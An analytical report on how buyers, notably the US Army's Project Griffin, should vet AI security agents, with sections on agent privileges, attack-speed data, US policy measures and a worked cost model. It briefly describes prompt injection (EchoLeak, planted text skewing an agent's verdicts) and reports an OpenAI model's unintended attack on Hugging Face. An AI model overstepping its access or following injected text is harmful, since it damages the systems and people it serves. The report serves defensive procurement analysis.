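# Speed and Assurance in Buying AI Security Tools Under Threat

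## AI security tools and what their buyers take on trust

An AI security tool is a product that uses artificial intelligence to find, report or stop attacks on computer systems, or to find the software flaws that attackers exploit. Some of these tools only inform the people who run a network. An AI security agent also takes actions, such as isolating a computer, changing a firewall rule or editing code. Attackers use AI too, and their attacks can move faster than a human analyst can respond, so buyers are strongly drawn to agents. But an agent can only defend what it can reach, so it needs access to mail, user accounts and security settings, much the same access an intruder would want. A buyer in a hurry may grant that access to a product that nobody has examined.

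The US Army faces this choice in Project Griffin, a programme it opened to industry in August 2026. Its sensors produce more data than its analysts can work through in time. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army therefore wants a system, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), that separates real threats from false alerts, then isolates machines or blocks traffic on its own, with a service ticket for every action. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, described his worry to vendors at a conference that month: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* also reports that Sok called the recent attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, a reality check. Nobody had intended that attack,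 but an adversary would attack deliberately.

The project has deliberately moved quickly. It grew out of an exercise on 27 April 2026, in which 14 technology executives worked through an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis where AI-run attacks outpaced human defenders. The aim, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), was to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reported that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, did not want the call for proposals to stay open for months. Vendors had about a week to answer it, and more than 100 did. By 12 October the Army had cut them to ten and then to two, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost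 AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services and the technology firm World Wide Technology (WWT) were chosen for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. Taking six or seven weeks to choose two pilot vendors is hardly reckless, but the dates illustrate threat pressure, the push to buy or deploy quickly because the buyer expects attacks or is already suffering them.

The Army asked for safeguards that let administrators set how confident IRON must be before it acts, stop pending actions within seconds with a master kill switch, and undo the commands it has issued. These controls help an operator who notices that something has gone wrong, but they give no information about the people who built the agent, the model behind it, or whoever can later update it.

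### Four levels of privilege

A tool's privilege is what it is technically able to read, change or switch off. Privilege matters more than the product's label because it determines the most damage the tool could do. AI security tools fall into four levels of privilege.

1. Read and report. The tool looks at data and writes up what it found. The security company UnderDefense (2026) describes investigation agents of this sort: their connections to the customer's systems are read-only, and the agents write only to the company's own incident record. Agents that look for software flaws belong here too, so long as they stop at a report. Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used general-purpose models to find around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and found that testing each suspected flaw against running software cut the false reports considerably.
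2. Recommend. The tool proposes a verdict or a response and a person decides. Crogl, a company that sells AI for security teams, markets its product this way: it investigates every alert and documents what it did, and the customer's analysts make the call.
3. Act reversibly. The tool changes something that staff can change back. Microsoft's Defender can cut a device or a user off from the network automatically during an attack, and an administrator can later open the list of actions and choose Undo.
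4. Act irreversibly. No command brings back a wiped disk or a message that the agent has deleted for good. CrowdStrike's Charlotte Agentic SOAR, which automates responses to attacks, comes nearest among current products. CrowdStrike lets customers set the autonomy of each workflow, from human approval up to fully autonomous execution. Whether a given workflow is irreversible depends on the commands the customer puts into it, but at the top setting nobody looks at a command before it runs.

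Undoing a command only restores a setting. IRON's commands are to range from temporary firewall blocks to patching, and if a patch breaks a logistics application, rolling it back does not recover the time lost while the application was down. Tools can also be given more power to act after purchase. Pugh praised an existing Army programme, Panoptic Junction, for identifying threats and wants it to start acting on them.

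### One alert, step by step

A detection rule might raise an alert when a laptop in a finance department runs a command encoded to hide its contents. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has published how its own security team's AI agents handle such an alert, including the prompts. Its account covers most of the process, and other vendors' products handle the part that Elastic leaves to a person.

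The agent first needs data. Elastic's workflow fetches the rule author's handling instructions and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days. It also fetches the employee's personnel record, including whether the person joined within the last 90 days or will leave within the next 90. The buyer is trusting the connectors, the software that holds the credentials for each system and retrieves data from it. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, for example, needs permission to read the content of employees' mail to judge suspicious emails.

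Some of that data comes from the attacker, who wrote the command on the laptop and perhaps the email that delivered it. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text planted in material an AI reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, through EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched, a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak along with earlier research in which planted web pages and documents hijacked tool-using systems. EchoLeak does not fit the four levels perfectly, because leaking data is irreversible, yet an assistant can do it with only the ability to read and some way of sending text out.

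Next the agent calls a model. Elastic runs three agents in a row. The first compares the alert with past cases, the second investigates, and the third writes the summary that the analyst sees. The buyer now trusts the model provider with the data (command lines, names, who is about to leave the company) and with judging the alert. The provider is often a different firm from the vendor. Buyers of Crogl's free version use their own account with a model provider, which bills them separately, and CrowdStrike's customers can choose the model for the agents they build. Buyers can keep the data in-house by running the model on their own machines, as a post on Splunk's community blog demonstrates, but they still rely on whoever trained the model for the quality of its verdicts.

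Elastic gives its pattern-matching agent no tools and says that injected text therefore cannot override the agent's behaviour. Without tools, the agent cannot be made to take actions, but I think injected text could still change its verdicts. Its output goes directly to the investigating agent, which has tools, so a planted sentence that skews the comparison could also skew the investigation.

The investigating agent then calls tools to search for more evidence, such as other alerts within five minutes of this one. Many products make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Splunk's *MCP and the Agentic SOC* describes as an open standard that gives agents a common way to reach data, tools and actions. The agent's access token determines what it can do, regardless of the claims in the sales material. The connectors may come from yet another company. In Project Griffin, the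 Army contracts with WWT, which relies on Crogl to connect the agents to the Army's security tools, and the agents also depend on some company's model.

The last step is acting on the verdict. At Elastic, the summary arrives in a chat channel and an analyst closes the case with one click. Microsoft's triage agent closes alerts it classifies as false without a click and leaves the others open for an analyst. If the verdict is "attack", Defender can also disable the user's account. By default, according to Microsoft's documentation, such actions run under the LocalSystem account of the domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to a Windows network. LocalSystem is the most powerful built-in account on that server, so the buyer is trusting the vendor's code with something close to full control of the network. A wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than a wrongly disabled account,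 because no user calls to complain, and the intruder stays on the network.

An AI security agent may change between one alert and the next. Microsoft introduced its Security Alert Triage Agent for phishing emails, has since extended it to cloud and identity alerts, and expects to add more alert types. Customers choose which types to switch on, but a buyer who examined the phishing version has not examined the current one. Buyers must then trust the update channel, meaning the vendor's build system and everyone with access to it. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier's product, update or access. In 2023, for example, attackers used a flaw in the file-transfer application MOVEit to expose the personal data of millions of people across some 2,000 organisations. Security products are exposed to this too, as the compromise of Trivy, an open-source scanner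 for software flaws, showed.

### Evidence in place of trust

Assurance is evidence that justifies trusting a product and its maker to a stated degree. One example is an independent assessor's report on a system. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, offers contract wording in *Security and Privacy Requirements for IT Acquisition Efforts* (2025) that requires suppliers to provide such a report for systems at the "moderate" impact level or higher. Vetting is the buyer's work of gathering and judging such evidence, before and after the purchase.

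The evidence comes in several forms, and people in a hurry tend to run them together:

- An attestation is a supplier's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. A vendor that signs a letter promising never to train models on customers' alerts has given one.
- A certification is a statement by an outside assessor that a product or organisation meets a standard, such as an auditor's certificate that a vendor manages information security according to ISO/IEC 27001.
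- An authorization to operate is a government official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. Software needs this kind of approval before it runs on an Army network, and in October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed the process up, as Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported.
- A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components inside a piece of software. When the Log4Shell flaw came to light in 2021, it affected about 17,000 Java packages, and an organisation holding such lists could search them for the faulty library.
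- Build provenance consists of verifiable records of which source code and which process produced a given release. With them a buyer can confirm that an update came from the vendor's own build system.

Unlike other forms of assurance, an authorization to operate records that someone with authority has accepted a risk, and it is only as reliable as the evidence that person had. A supplier writes its own attestation, which makes it quick to obtain but weak as evidence.

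These documents contain little about how an agent behaves when something goes wrong, so a buyer has to examine the running system. Qi and colleagues attach a control to each stage of an agent's work: filters on what it reads, a check of its plan against fixed constraints, permission gates and sandboxes (isolated environments) around its actions, and tamper-evident logs throughout. A buyer can ask a vendor to demonstrate each of these, and a vendor that cannot show the permission gate working probably does not have a good one.

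### Two risks and one dilemma

An AI security tool can fail to work or do harm. Elastic candidly reports that its first attempt failed to work. Its agents' verdicts were right about 60% of the time, analysts stopped reading the summaries, and cases took longer to handle than they had without the agents. Elastic then gave the agents more context, kept the same models, and reports 92% accuracy. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because Elastic counts a verdict as correct when it matches the analyst's stated reason for closing the case. Analysts now have a button marked "Close Case: AI Correct", which they may sometimes choose for convenience.

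A tool can work perfectly and still cause harm. In May 2026 Microsoft previewed automatic device isolation in Defender. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported a warning, in a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the new function to disable every user account. A trial that replayed last month's alerts would not reveal this risk, however well the tool scored on detection. To find it, someone has to attack the tool, or at least review its permissions as an attacker would. A buyer can therefore have excellent evidence on whether a tool works and none on whether an attacker could misuse it, and vendors mostly advertise the first kind.

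A tool's privileges determine how much harm its mistakes can do. A wrong verdict wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time if the tool can only report, but it cuts off a payroll server if the tool can act. When a tool doesn't work, the buyer loses the money spent on buying and maintaining it, along with any older defences retired to make room for it. The damage from a harmful tool can extend to anything its privileges let it reach.

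Each day a buyer spends checking a tool delays the protection it would give, but each skipped check leaves part of a privileged product unexamined. The harm from waiting is limited to what the tool would have stopped during the delay, which is nothing if the tool does not work. The risk from a skipped check lasts as long as the tool stays installed, unless someone does the check later.

That difference is the case for provisional approval, which lets a buyer use a tool with limited privilege until a fixed date while fuller checks continue. Army Cyber Command does something close to this with agents it builds itself. The agents train in a sandbox, then work on the Army's network while people check the results, and the command loosens their limits step by step. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had yet strayed. But an agent that may only recommend actions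 cannot stop an overnight attack when nobody is there to read the recommendation. How much this matters depends on how fast attackers move.

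## What it costs to wait: attack speed, tool performance and orders to adopt

Published estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a new flaw range from minus seven days to 80 days, so a vendor can cite one to justify almost any degree of urgency. The estimates measure different things, and only some help a buyer judge whether it can safely spend another two weeks checking a tool.

### How fast attackers use a new flaw

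The usual measure of attack speed is time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure, or the release of its patch, and the first known attack that uses it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimated the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, so on average attackers were using a flaw a week before its maker released a patch. Google's figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

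An average can fall below zero because it includes zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before any fix exists. A few that spies used quietly for months can lower it a lot, and faster patching would have stopped none of those early attacks. Mandiant's number is therefore a decent argument for better detection, which vendors of AI security agents sell, but a weak one for patching deadlines. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) also draws on Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, so its cases probably lean towards victims with serious enemies and the money to hire investigators.

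The 80-day figure comes from VulnCheck, a vendor of data on exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 flaws that the company added to its list in the first half of 2026 and measures the time from each flaw's publication to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which suggests that attacks are coming sooner, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

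The age breakdown in the fuller version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that the median dropped mainly because attackers began exploiting fewer old flaws. Flaws more than a year old made up about 30% of the total, down from roughly 36% in 2025. Attackers were hardly any quicker with new flaws, exploiting about 39% of the total within 31 days of publication, compared with 38% in 2025.

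Raw counts support this. Garrity groups flaws into half-year batches by publication date. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws from the newest batch within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 in the batches he compares from 2024 and 2025, while the number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months. He warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, so the count for the newest batch may rise.

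Estimates of exploitation depend on whose list one uses. For the same half-year, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws and found 82 in the official list kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian government networks, while VulnCheck counted 495. Another vendor, Rapid7 (2026), counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, about double the 71 of a year earlier, while VulnCheck's early-exploitation counts were flat.

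Verizon, the telecoms company, collects breach records from almost a hundred contributors, and its data are more useful on the defenders' side. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of a sample of 19,905 breaches, making flaws the most common way in. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The patching figures cover 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which also notes that the data predate the surge in AI flaw-finding. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026), nevertheless says AI has shrunk the defenders' window "from months to mere hours", but gives no sample for the figure in hours.

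A rough comparison of the 43 days with VulnCheck's breakdown suggests that attackers reach about two in five of the flaws they will ever use before a typical organisation has finished patching. The two periods start at different moments, but the delay is alarming even without the figures in hours, and defenders were already late before AI sped up.

### Attacks run by AI agents

Those measurements all end by June 2026, and the attacks that now worry officials most came later. On 30 November CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, software such as ARTEX and PentAGI that hands the stages of a break-in to AI agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but gives no total. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal,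 state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

Florian Schütz, who directs Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed five attacks with AI agents in late November, four of them successful. Three targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those got in without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These figures don't give a reliable success rate, because victims came forward voluntarily and a company whose firewall blocked an agent would have had little to report. The agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but this doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

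Other agencies describe the same thing but give no counts. Italy's incident-response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, adapting their actions within seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Germany has also issued such an alert, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

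For a buyer considering an agent that can act on its own, the important change is how fast attackers now move inside the network. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes some of these intrusions going from first foothold to stolen data in minutes, although the frameworks give up stealth to get that speed. According to Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". That delay is the best argument for buying agents quickly and giving them power to act.

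Criminals were already getting faster before the frameworks appeared. Mandiant found that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group, often one that deploys ransomware, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, and the second group attacks when it chooses, so the 22 seconds is not a deadline for analysts to respond.

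Yet the agencies agree that the weaknesses are old. CISA found that the frameworks change neither the attackers' methods nor the flaws they target. The British list includes passwords left in code repositories and services with default logins or none. The official advice that Zorz summarises is also conventional. It is to take systems off the public internet, patch, use login methods that resist phishing, limit permissions, divide up the network, and improve detection of automated intrusions. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to what people need for their work. Most of this requires no new product. An organisation that spends the weeks of a vendor review on these measures is therefore better protected while it waits, and leaves less for the tool to prevent.

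### Two alarms and what followed

In October 2026 a leak came close to testing the worst fears about how fast attackers with AI can move. PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws got out early, and many people expected attackers to move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

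The five quiet days are weak evidence that the threat was small. The decoys show that working attacks existed, and administrators may have prevented the wave by acting quickly. They installed a free patch and restricted access for a while, so the episode supports urgent patching but gives a buyer no reason to cut short the review of a security agent.

The other alarm concerned Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted this model to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Those organisations used it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding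 flaws was unclear.

Better exploitation matters even to organisations that never face a zero-day. A patch reveals where the flaw was, and a model that can turn that hint into a working attack leaves organisations less time to install the patch. On trend alone, models would have reached that level by about November 2026, only seven months after April, so the warning was early but not wrong. The separate doubt about flaw-finding mostly concerns the sales pitch for AI scanners.

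Criminals' earlier use of AI looks fairly modest. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over about a year, 832 by Anthropic's count. Verizon published an analysis of 793 such accounts. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) notes that under 1% of them rated as high or critical risk, and Verizon found that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved uncommon techniques. These accounts represent only the people Anthropic caught on its own models. TechTarget reported that Verizon's researchers also warned their assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published. They were perhaps half right, since the autumn's attacks used familiar methods at a new speed. Anthropic's study hinted at this. It found that dangerous users now stood out for orchestration, the ability to run many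 steps together, rather than for technical skill. A framework such as ARTEX supplies that ability ready-made.

### What the tools prevent

A delay in buying does harm only if an attack arrives during the delay, the tool would have caught it, and nothing the buyer already owns would have stopped it. Expressing that harm in money requires an estimate for each condition, and the field evidence for some of them is poor.

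The evidence on performance is best for tools that find flaws, but there is a wide gap between finding flaws and preventing attacks. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, reports that Anthropic and its partners identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's count of findings reached 23,019. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to entries in the public catalogue of flaws, and attackers had used one of those.

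| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings that Anthropic reported | 23,019 |
| Findings with a published catalogue entry | 126 |
| Published flaws that attackers are known to have used | 1 |

Garrity reads this as hype. A kinder reading is that makers often fix flaws before publishing them, which is what defenders want. But Anthropic's public ledger had not grown since its launch in May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest were real or how many were fixed. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of a larger set of 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. That rate does not suggest that AI-found flaws are especially dangerous to leave unfixed for a few weeks.

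The bottleneck is fixing flaws. In Verizon's data, the median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes flaw reports piling up until schemes that received them closed, including the one run by cURL, a widely used open-source data-transfer tool. An organisation that cannot fix what its current scanner finds gains little from a better one, so it loses little by taking a month to vet one. It also benefits from other people's scanners. PHP's users, for example, got the October fixes whether or not they had bought anything.

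There is less evidence on agents that respond to attacks, and most of it comes from the sellers. Elastic tested its alert-handling agents with its own staff and without a control group. The first version was unsuccessful, so a customer who had put off buying it would have been better off. Elastic scored the agents on their agreement with an analyst, which only indirectly measures whether they stop attacks.

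In Mandiant's investigations, the median intruder went undiscovered for 14 days in 2025, up from 11, even though victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43%. Mandiant attributes the longer stays largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, and the median was 122 days in both groups of cases. A tool that arrives three weeks late can still catch an intruder who stays for months, with some loss, but it will miss one who finishes in minutes. The harm from delay therefore depends heavily on which intruder the buyer expects, and a buyer with exposed services and no night shift has the most reason to hurry.

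A new tool also brings risk, which buyers have to weigh against the attacks it prevents. Garrity found that security tools, including products from Splunk, Microsoft and Trend Micro, were among the categories attackers exploited fastest in the first half of 2026, probably because organisations install them widely and give them deep access. His list for the period also includes 28 exploited flaws in AI products.

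### What governments have ordered

In June and July 2026 the US government issued four measures that vendors can cite as reasons to buy AI security tools now, but none of them orders anyone to buy one.

| Measure | On buying | On vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Tells CISA to widen access to AI-enabled defences within 30 days | No checks on vendors or their products |
| NSPM-11, 5 June | Orders faster adoption of AI in general, with procurement revised within 120 days | Requires tests, and contract clauses against vendor interference |
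| BOD 26-04, 10 June | Orders patching, within three days for the worst flaws | No checks on AI vendors |
| Gold Eagle, 14 July | Invites voluntary cooperation on finding and fixing flaws | Published no terms for participants |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) mostly assigns tasks to officials. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian networks, to expand federal services that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools, and to make such tools easier to get. The intended recipients include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are the buyers least likely to employ anyone who can vet an AI vendor. The order does not provide vetting for them, so any vetting falls to separate programmes, such as the government's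 fast approval schemes for cloud services.

It does set up one test, a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability that agencies were to build within 60 days. Developers may voluntarily show models that score above a threshold, called "covered frontier models", to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Hacking ability is different from safety as a component, since a model that scores low could still run inside a badly built agent with an administrator's password.

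Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the order required. The White House announced it 42 days after the order, and it has begun to take in and rank reported flaws and to coordinate scanning, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The firm found that much of the design was still unstated, including who takes part, what participants commit to, and how long findings stay within the group. FDD worries that a single store of unpatched flaws will attract attackers. But Gold Eagle may reduce the pressure to buy, since an organisation that receives a ranked list of urgent fixes has less need for its own AI scanner.

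CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) has the strictest deadlines. It sets the urgency of a fix by whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on CISA's exploited list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives partial or total control. If a flaw meets the most serious condition on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether an intruder is already inside. The least urgent fixes can wait for the next major upgrade. ExecutiveGov reported that agencies had 180 days to start meeting the timelines, so they must start by 7 December 2026. The directive binds only civilian agencies, so it probably does not apply to the Army's Project Griffin.

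CISA justified it cautiously, writing that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack. According to ExecutiveGov, officials had been discussing a three-day limit in May, and reports about Mythos intensified those discussions. That response was reasonable given Epoch AI's evidence that Mythos's real gain was in exploitation. Tod Beardsley, who once led CISA's response to software flaws, has cautioned that overly aggressive timelines can overwhelm IT teams and make it harder for them to prioritize.

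A patching order can still push agencies towards AI tools. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the accompanying guidance recommends deciding within two hours of a flaw's listing whether the tightest deadline applies, collecting evidence and patching within 24 hours, and producing a forensic report within 72 hours. A short-staffed agency will be tempted to automate these steps. Tenable, which sells software for managing such flaws, says organisations relying on periodic scans face "a significant gap" in compliance. That may well be true, but an agency can close the gap with either an AI agent or asset lists and extra staff, and the directive's deadlines don't excuse it from checking any product it buys.

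NSPM-11, a national security presidential memorandum, comes closest to an order to buy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it directs the military and intelligence agencies to bring in the most advanced models rapidly and from several vendors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their procurement processes for speed, write standard methods for testing AI, and write a joint strategy for risk and assurance. All three were due on 3 October, and the summary mentions no requirement that the testing methods be ready before the faster buying process.

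The memorandum also contains the most specific demand on vendors in any of the four measures. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system, degrade it or materially modify it. The White House's version is softer and bars anyone from doing these things without prior approval. The difference matters for AI security agents because many run on the vendor's servers and change whenever the vendor updates the model. A strict reading of the clause would rule out most of those products. If the clause instead requires the vendor to ask first, the buyer would have a chance to examine each update, but the vendor would be slower to respond when an update goes wrong and the quickest remedy is to switch the agent off.

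## How much checking is worth the delay: a worked model

A buyer can put the cost of delay and the value of checking into one sum. The net value in dollars of a review lasting t days, compared with installing the tool at once, is:

net value = c(t) × p × D − t × b

Here p is the yearly chance that the tool causes a serious problem, for example because an attacker takes it over or a bad update halts the network. D is the damage such a problem does, and c(t) is the share of those problems that t days of review catch. Each day of review leaves the buyer without protection worth b. The formula covers one year of use after approval, so p × D is the expected harm from an unchecked tool in that year.

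System administrators face the same trade-off with patches, and Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, wrote it down more than two decades ago. A patch may break the system, but that risk falls as other people install it and complain. The flaw it fixes may let an attacker in, and that risk rises as attack scripts spread. Their rule is to install at the first moment when

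p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

The two p terms are the chances of a bad patch and of a breach. The e terms are the costs of recovering from a bad patch, applying the patch and recovering from a breach. Beattie and colleagues say total risk is lowest when the two sides are equal. Strictly, it is lowest when one more day of waiting costs as much as it saves, which may be a different day. The example below therefore compares what each extra day costs with what it saves.

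### A hospital with invented numbers

Every input in this example is invented. Suppose a hospital has a 20% chance each year of a breach that would cost $10m, and an AI security agent would cut that risk by 30%. The agent is worth 0.20 × $10m × 0.30 = $600,000 a year, so b is about $1,644 a day. Suppose also that p is 2% and D is $20m, which is more than the breach would cost because the agent can reach more of the network than most intruders do. The expected harm from an unchecked agent in its first year is then $400,000.

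The hospital considers three plans. A 5-day check catches a third of the problems, and a 90-day review catches half. Under the third plan, provisional approval, the hospital does the 5-day check, runs the agent read-only for 85 days while the review continues, and gives it full access on day 90. Read-only use brings half the benefit of full access and exposes the hospital to a tenth of the damage. It adds a small cost of about $6,000 (2/3 × 1/10 × 85/365 × $400,000), because two-thirds of the problems are still in the agent during those 85 days.

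| Plan | Harm avoided | Protection forgone | Harm while read-only | Net value | Net value if D is $40m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-day check | $133,000 | $8,000 | none | $125,000 | $258,000 |
| 90-day review | $200,000 | $148,000 | none | $52,000 | $252,000 |
| 5-day check, then 85 days read-only | $200,000 | $78,000 | $6,000 | $116,000 | $309,000 |

Each of the first five days of checking is worth about $26,700 and costs $1,644, so a short check is much better than none. Checking for another 85 days finds only another sixth of the problems, which is worth about $784 a day. That is less than half the daily cost of going without the agent, so the 90-day review ranks last. Read-only use lowers the daily cost to about $895, which is still slightly more than the benefit.

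Doubling D doubles the return on those 85 days, to about $1,569 a day. Keeping the agent switched off still costs slightly more than that, but read-only use now costs only $968 a day, so provisional approval becomes the best option. With b and the catch rates fixed, the ranking depends only on p × D. Provisional approval beats the short check when p × D exceeds about $462,000 a year, just above the hospital's $400,000.

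Counting only one year of avoided harm favours short reviews. If the hospital keeps the agent for three years and nothing else uncovers the remaining problems, the avoided harm triples, and the net values become about $392,000 for the short check, $452,000 for the 90-day review and $516,000 for the provisional approval. The formula also omits the reviewers' wages and assumes the vendor fixes whatever they find without further delay.

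The formula also doesn't show that in the doubled case, the best plan is never to grant full access, at least until somebody finds a way to catch more than half the problems. An unchecked agent would cause $800,000 of expected harm a year against $600,000 of benefit, so a hospital that skipped the check would do better to buy nothing. Even after the 90-day review, full access is worth only $200,000 a year, compared with $260,000 for leaving the agent read-only.

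### Whether anyone can estimate p

Nobody publishes a yearly rate of serious problems per security product, and an AI security agent that has been on the market for a year has little record from which to estimate one. Past rates would also be a poor guide because a product becomes more attractive to attackers as it gains popularity or privilege, which raises its p.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update crashed Windows machines around the world, gives a rough idea of scale. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of hospitals' internet-facing services and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. If an event that size happened once in ten years, a hospital's yearly chance of being affected would be about 3%. The ten years is a guess, and some of the 759 were probably having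 ordinary outages that day. The typical damage was also probably far below $20m, since 58% of the affected services whose recovery the scans timed were back within six hours. Even with these caveats, 2% does not look absurd.

An exact p matters less than it seems, because the hospital only needs to know which of four ranges it falls in. With D at $20m and the other inputs unchanged, the ranges are:

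| Yearly chance of a serious problem | Best course |
|---|---|
| Under 0.12% | Install at once |
| 0.12% to 2.3% | 5-day check, then full access |
| 2.3% to 3.3% | 5-day check, read-only to day 90, then full access |
| Over 3.3% | 5-day check, then read-only indefinitely |

To justify skipping the short check, a buyer would have to believe that agents like this one cause a serious problem less than once in about 800 years of use. No vendor of a new product has evidence for that. The other boundaries are close together, and nobody can estimate p well enough to tell 2% from 3.5%, so the choice between full and read-only access cannot rest on p. The buyer has some control over D, though, because D depends largely on the agent's privileges.

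### The other inputs

The $10m breach cost is within the published range. IBM's 2026 survey put the average health-care breach at $6.64m, down from $7.42m a year earlier (Becker's Hospital Review, *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*). The American average across all industries was about $11.5m (Claims Journal, *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average*, 2026). *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives $10m as the average cost when an attack forces a hospital into downtime, which lasts more than 24 days on average. The choice of figure matters because at $6.64m the provisional approval (about $142,000) beats the short check (about $128,000) even with D at $20m.

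The 20% risk is harder to check. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research that tries to quantify cyber risk, found that even whether breaches are becoming more frequent is contested, and that simple statistical relationships in this field produce spurious results.

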